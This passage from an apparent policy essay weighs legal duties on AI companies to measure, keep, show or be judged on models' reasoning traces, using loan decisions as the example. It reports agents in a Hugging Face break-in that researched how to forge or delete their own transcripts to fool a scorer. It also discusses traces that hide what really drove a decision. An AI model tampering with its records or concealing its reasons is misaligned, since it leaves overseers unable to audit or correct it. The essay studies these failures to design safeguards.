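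Requiring companies to measure how much their models depend on written reasoning seems more promising than requiring the models to write out reasons. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants all leading developers to publish figures on how much their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. A company that supplies a model to a bank could similarly report how often the model's answers change when someone edits its traces. A regulator would then know whether the traces were worth reading before relying on them. Reporting these figures would also create little pressure to rationalize, because nobody would be grading individual traces.

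### Requiring companies to keep traces

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the value of stored traces. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and the message board the agents had used. OpenAI concluded that its usual system for monitoring traces would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running.

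The transcripts were imperfect evidence. The agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete them because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better forgeries. A duty to keep traces should therefore require companies to store them where the model cannot change them.

Companies should also keep what is needed to test the traces. METR could not run the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. An investigator with only a transcript can read the stated reason but cannot change one fact and rerun the model to see whether it would have acted differently. For a refused loan, a useful record would include the trace, the full prompt, and the exact model version and settings.

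The duty need not be expensive for ordinary decisions. A trace of 2,000 words takes up about 12 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on a phone. Long agent runs would need more space, and keeping old models in working order would cost even more. Privacy is a more serious objection, because a trace may repeat an applicant's medical or financial details and speculate about them. Deleting traces after a fixed period, such as the 25 months used for credit applications, would limit the harm.

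A stored trace is recorded when the model makes its decision, so a company could not pass off a reason its lawyers later came up with as the model's own. *Chenery* restricts agencies in a similar way. The duty to keep traces also puts little direct pressure on their content, provided that nobody uses them to reward or penalize the model. But companies may respond as some officials do when they expect others to read their files, by putting less in writing. A developer worried about lawsuits could train its models to be brief and describe this as a saving. Regulators could partly guard against this by also requiring measurements of how much models can do without traces.

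On balance, the case for keeping traces is stronger than for any of the other three duties. Keeping traces gives investigators evidence they cannot recreate, and it does not require anyone to assume the evidence is complete.

### Requiring companies to show traces

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often show users a summary instead of the raw trace. This saves people from reading thousands of words and makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on the reasoning. But a summary can omit influences on the answer that the trace included. If a second model writes the summary, it has only the trace to work from, so it cannot restore anything the trace left out.

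The best argument for showing people the raw trace is that they know their own circumstances. A refused applicant could see that a model had confused them with someone else who had defaulted, whereas a regulator checking a sample of traces would have no reason to notice. People could also challenge bad reasoning even if it did not determine the result, much as they can challenge a judge's stated argument.

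One of these benefits, correcting facts, does not require a trace, because the lender could list the data it gave the model. Showing traces to applicants, unlike only keeping them, would also create pressure to change how the model writes them. Applicants would complain about traces that were rude, speculative or legally awkward, and the lender would ask its supplier for a model that wrote more suitable ones. The complaints would have much the same effect as Google's accidental penalty, even if nobody at the lender or the supplier meant to hide anything.

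A long trace may also make a false account more convincing. If an applicant's address influenced the decision but does not appear in the trace, a careful analysis of their debts would give them less reason to suspect this than a two-line refusal would.

It would be better to make raw traces available in a dispute, through a court or regulator that could also test the model. The CJEU set up a similar route for explanations that might reveal trade secrets. Only a small share of traces would reach a reader outside the company, so the company would have less reason to polish all of them. The applicant would still need a statement of the facts that affected the result, preferably checked with a counterfactual test. But most people never start a dispute, so many errors that an applicant would have spotted in the trace would go uncorrected.

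### Judging companies on what traces contain

Suppose a law fined a lender whenever its model's trace gave an applicant's address as a reason for refusal. The lender could find out why the model used addresses and correct the problem, which might take months and make the model less accurate. Or, in training, it could penalize traces that mention addresses. The second option is easier, but the evidence from Google and OpenAI suggests it would remove many of the mentions without reliably stopping the model from using addresses.

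A law can create the same incentive without fines. If a lender could defend itself against a discrimination claim by producing a trace that mentioned only the applicant's debts, it would benefit from using models that write such traces. Such a trace should therefore not be a defence, just as a judge should not accept a lawyer's strike of a juror merely because the notes in the file never mention race.

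Still, courts cannot sensibly ignore an incriminating trace. If a model writes that it will refuse a loan applicant because of where they live, a rule excluding that trace from court would protect the lender and harm the applicant. Because such traces could be used as evidence, the lender also has a reason to look for problems before an opponent does.

The law could treat the trace as evidence of an offence without making its content the offence. An investigator who found a mention of the address would rerun the application with a different address, and the lender would be liable if the result changed. Hiding the mention would then be less useful, because the investigator could run the same test on applications whose traces mentioned only debts. Lenders would still have some reason to hide it, since those whose traces mentioned addresses would attract more investigations. Regulation B gives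 a privilege to lenders who test themselves for discrimination and correct what they find. A similar privilege for problems that a company discovers in its own traces could partly reduce the incentive to hide them.

Safety monitoring is a milder form of judgment. If a company stops an agent because its trace mentions a plan to break into a website, this will not affect what the agent writes in future unless the company trains on the result. However, a developer that builds several versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms is also selecting for traces that do not mention such plans. This effect is probably weaker than that of a direct penalty, but it could add up over many releases.

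A ban on training against traces would address the problem more directly, and a regulator could enforce part of it by inspecting how a company calculates its rewards. But Google's penalty accidentally affected the model's reasoning, and rewards based only on final answers can also change traces. A company could follow the rule and still get less faithful traces. To detect this, the company could give the model the same hints at the start and end of training and compare how often the traces acknowledge the hints that changed an answer.
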